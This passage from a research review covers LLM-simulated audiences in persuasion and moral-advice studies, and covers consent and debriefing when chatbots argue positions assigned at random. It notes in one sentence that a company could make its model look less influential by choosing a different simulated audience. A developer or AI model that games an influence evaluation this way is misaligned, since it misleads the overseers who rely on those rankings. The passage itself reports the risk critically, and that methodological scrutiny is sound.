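Predicting who will change their mind is harder still. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, where posters mark the replies that changed their view. One reply in each pair had succeeded and the other had not. Eight models played the original poster and judged separately whether each reply would change their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but only slightly. The models were no better or worse on questions of value than on questions of fact or policy.

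Simulated people may also respond to a partner differently than real people do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents, all built on Llama 3.3, play a game in which pairs chose how much risk to take. Like the 764 humans who had played it earlier, the agents moved toward their partners' choices. But the estimated weight they gave to a partner's winnings was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for humans, and they showed no detectable tendency to respond when a partner had just moved toward them. This isn't a weight on advice, but a simulated advice-taker could fail to match humans in the same way.

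The most worrying evidence about comparing two AI models is that their ranking can depend on how the audience is simulated. Moore and colleagues tested five models and a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The naive persuader ranked first or second out of six when ordinary language models played the audience, but last when the simulated audience kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by rule. The order of the five real models changed too, so a company could make its model look less influential by choosing a different simulated audience. The rule-based audience seemed more human, but another language model made that judgment. In a small test against real people's final beliefs, the rule-based audience was hardly more accurate than the others.

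*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable evidence. The researchers recreated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o playing the participants, who decided as a group or advised a leader. The simulated effect went in the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. The simulated effect sizes were less accurate, and the simulations did not reproduce which kinds of people responded most. Using the simulations to correct unrepresentative human samples increased the average error.

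Simulations that correctly predict the direction of an effect can help researchers choose which experiments to run. But both models in the illustrative study will probably move people toward their advice, and none of these simulations is accurate enough to distinguish a weight of, say, 0.20 from one of 0.30. They could still help researchers find confusing dilemmas, test the software and catch a chatbot that stops using its assigned number.

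### Consent, deception and debriefing

A study of moral influence tries to change people's moral judgments, sometimes for the worse. Oleksa obtained consent, debriefed participants and argued that the dilemmas were harmless because they were hypothetical. Four short conversations probably were harmless, but that can't be taken for granted. Some researchers fear that advice about even a fictional accountant can change a participant's values, and if it can, the change would remain after the study ends.

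The risk is greater when the decisions are real. In one part of Moore and colleagues' study, participants named a decision they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 argued against the option they were leaning toward. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but a participant might act on an argument that the model made only because the experiment required it. The illustrative design therefore uses fictional cases, and should exclude recommendations to do anything seriously harmful.

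Maier and colleagues could promise participants that there would be no deception because their chatbot gave its own advice, and researchers could promise the same in the own-advice arms. That promise is harder to make in the assigned-position arms, where participants will naturally take the recommendation as the model's considered view even though a coin toss chose it. Announcing the coin toss beforehand would give people a good reason to ignore the advice. A reasonable compromise is to use a consent form in all five arms that explains that some chatbots in the study argue for positions the researchers gave them. This may lower the weights, but it should affect both models about equally. Researchers would not need to hide that the advisor is an AI, as Moore and colleagues did until the end of their study.

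Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants in the assigned-position arms about the coin toss, show them the best arguments for the other side, and correct any false claims in their conversations. They should then ask for one more rating, because a debriefing may not undo the change. If ratings stay where the chatbot moved them, participants may have found the argument good, but the researchers should find out before they recruit hundreds more people.

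Debriefing conflicts with measuring how long the effects last. A participant who learns today that the AI's position was assigned at random can't provide a clean measurement of the advice's effect in two weeks, but waiting to tell her would leave her with an opinion that the researchers chose at random. The design can avoid this by debriefing the assigned-position arms immediately and following up only the own-advice and control arms, whose participants weren't given a randomly chosen position.
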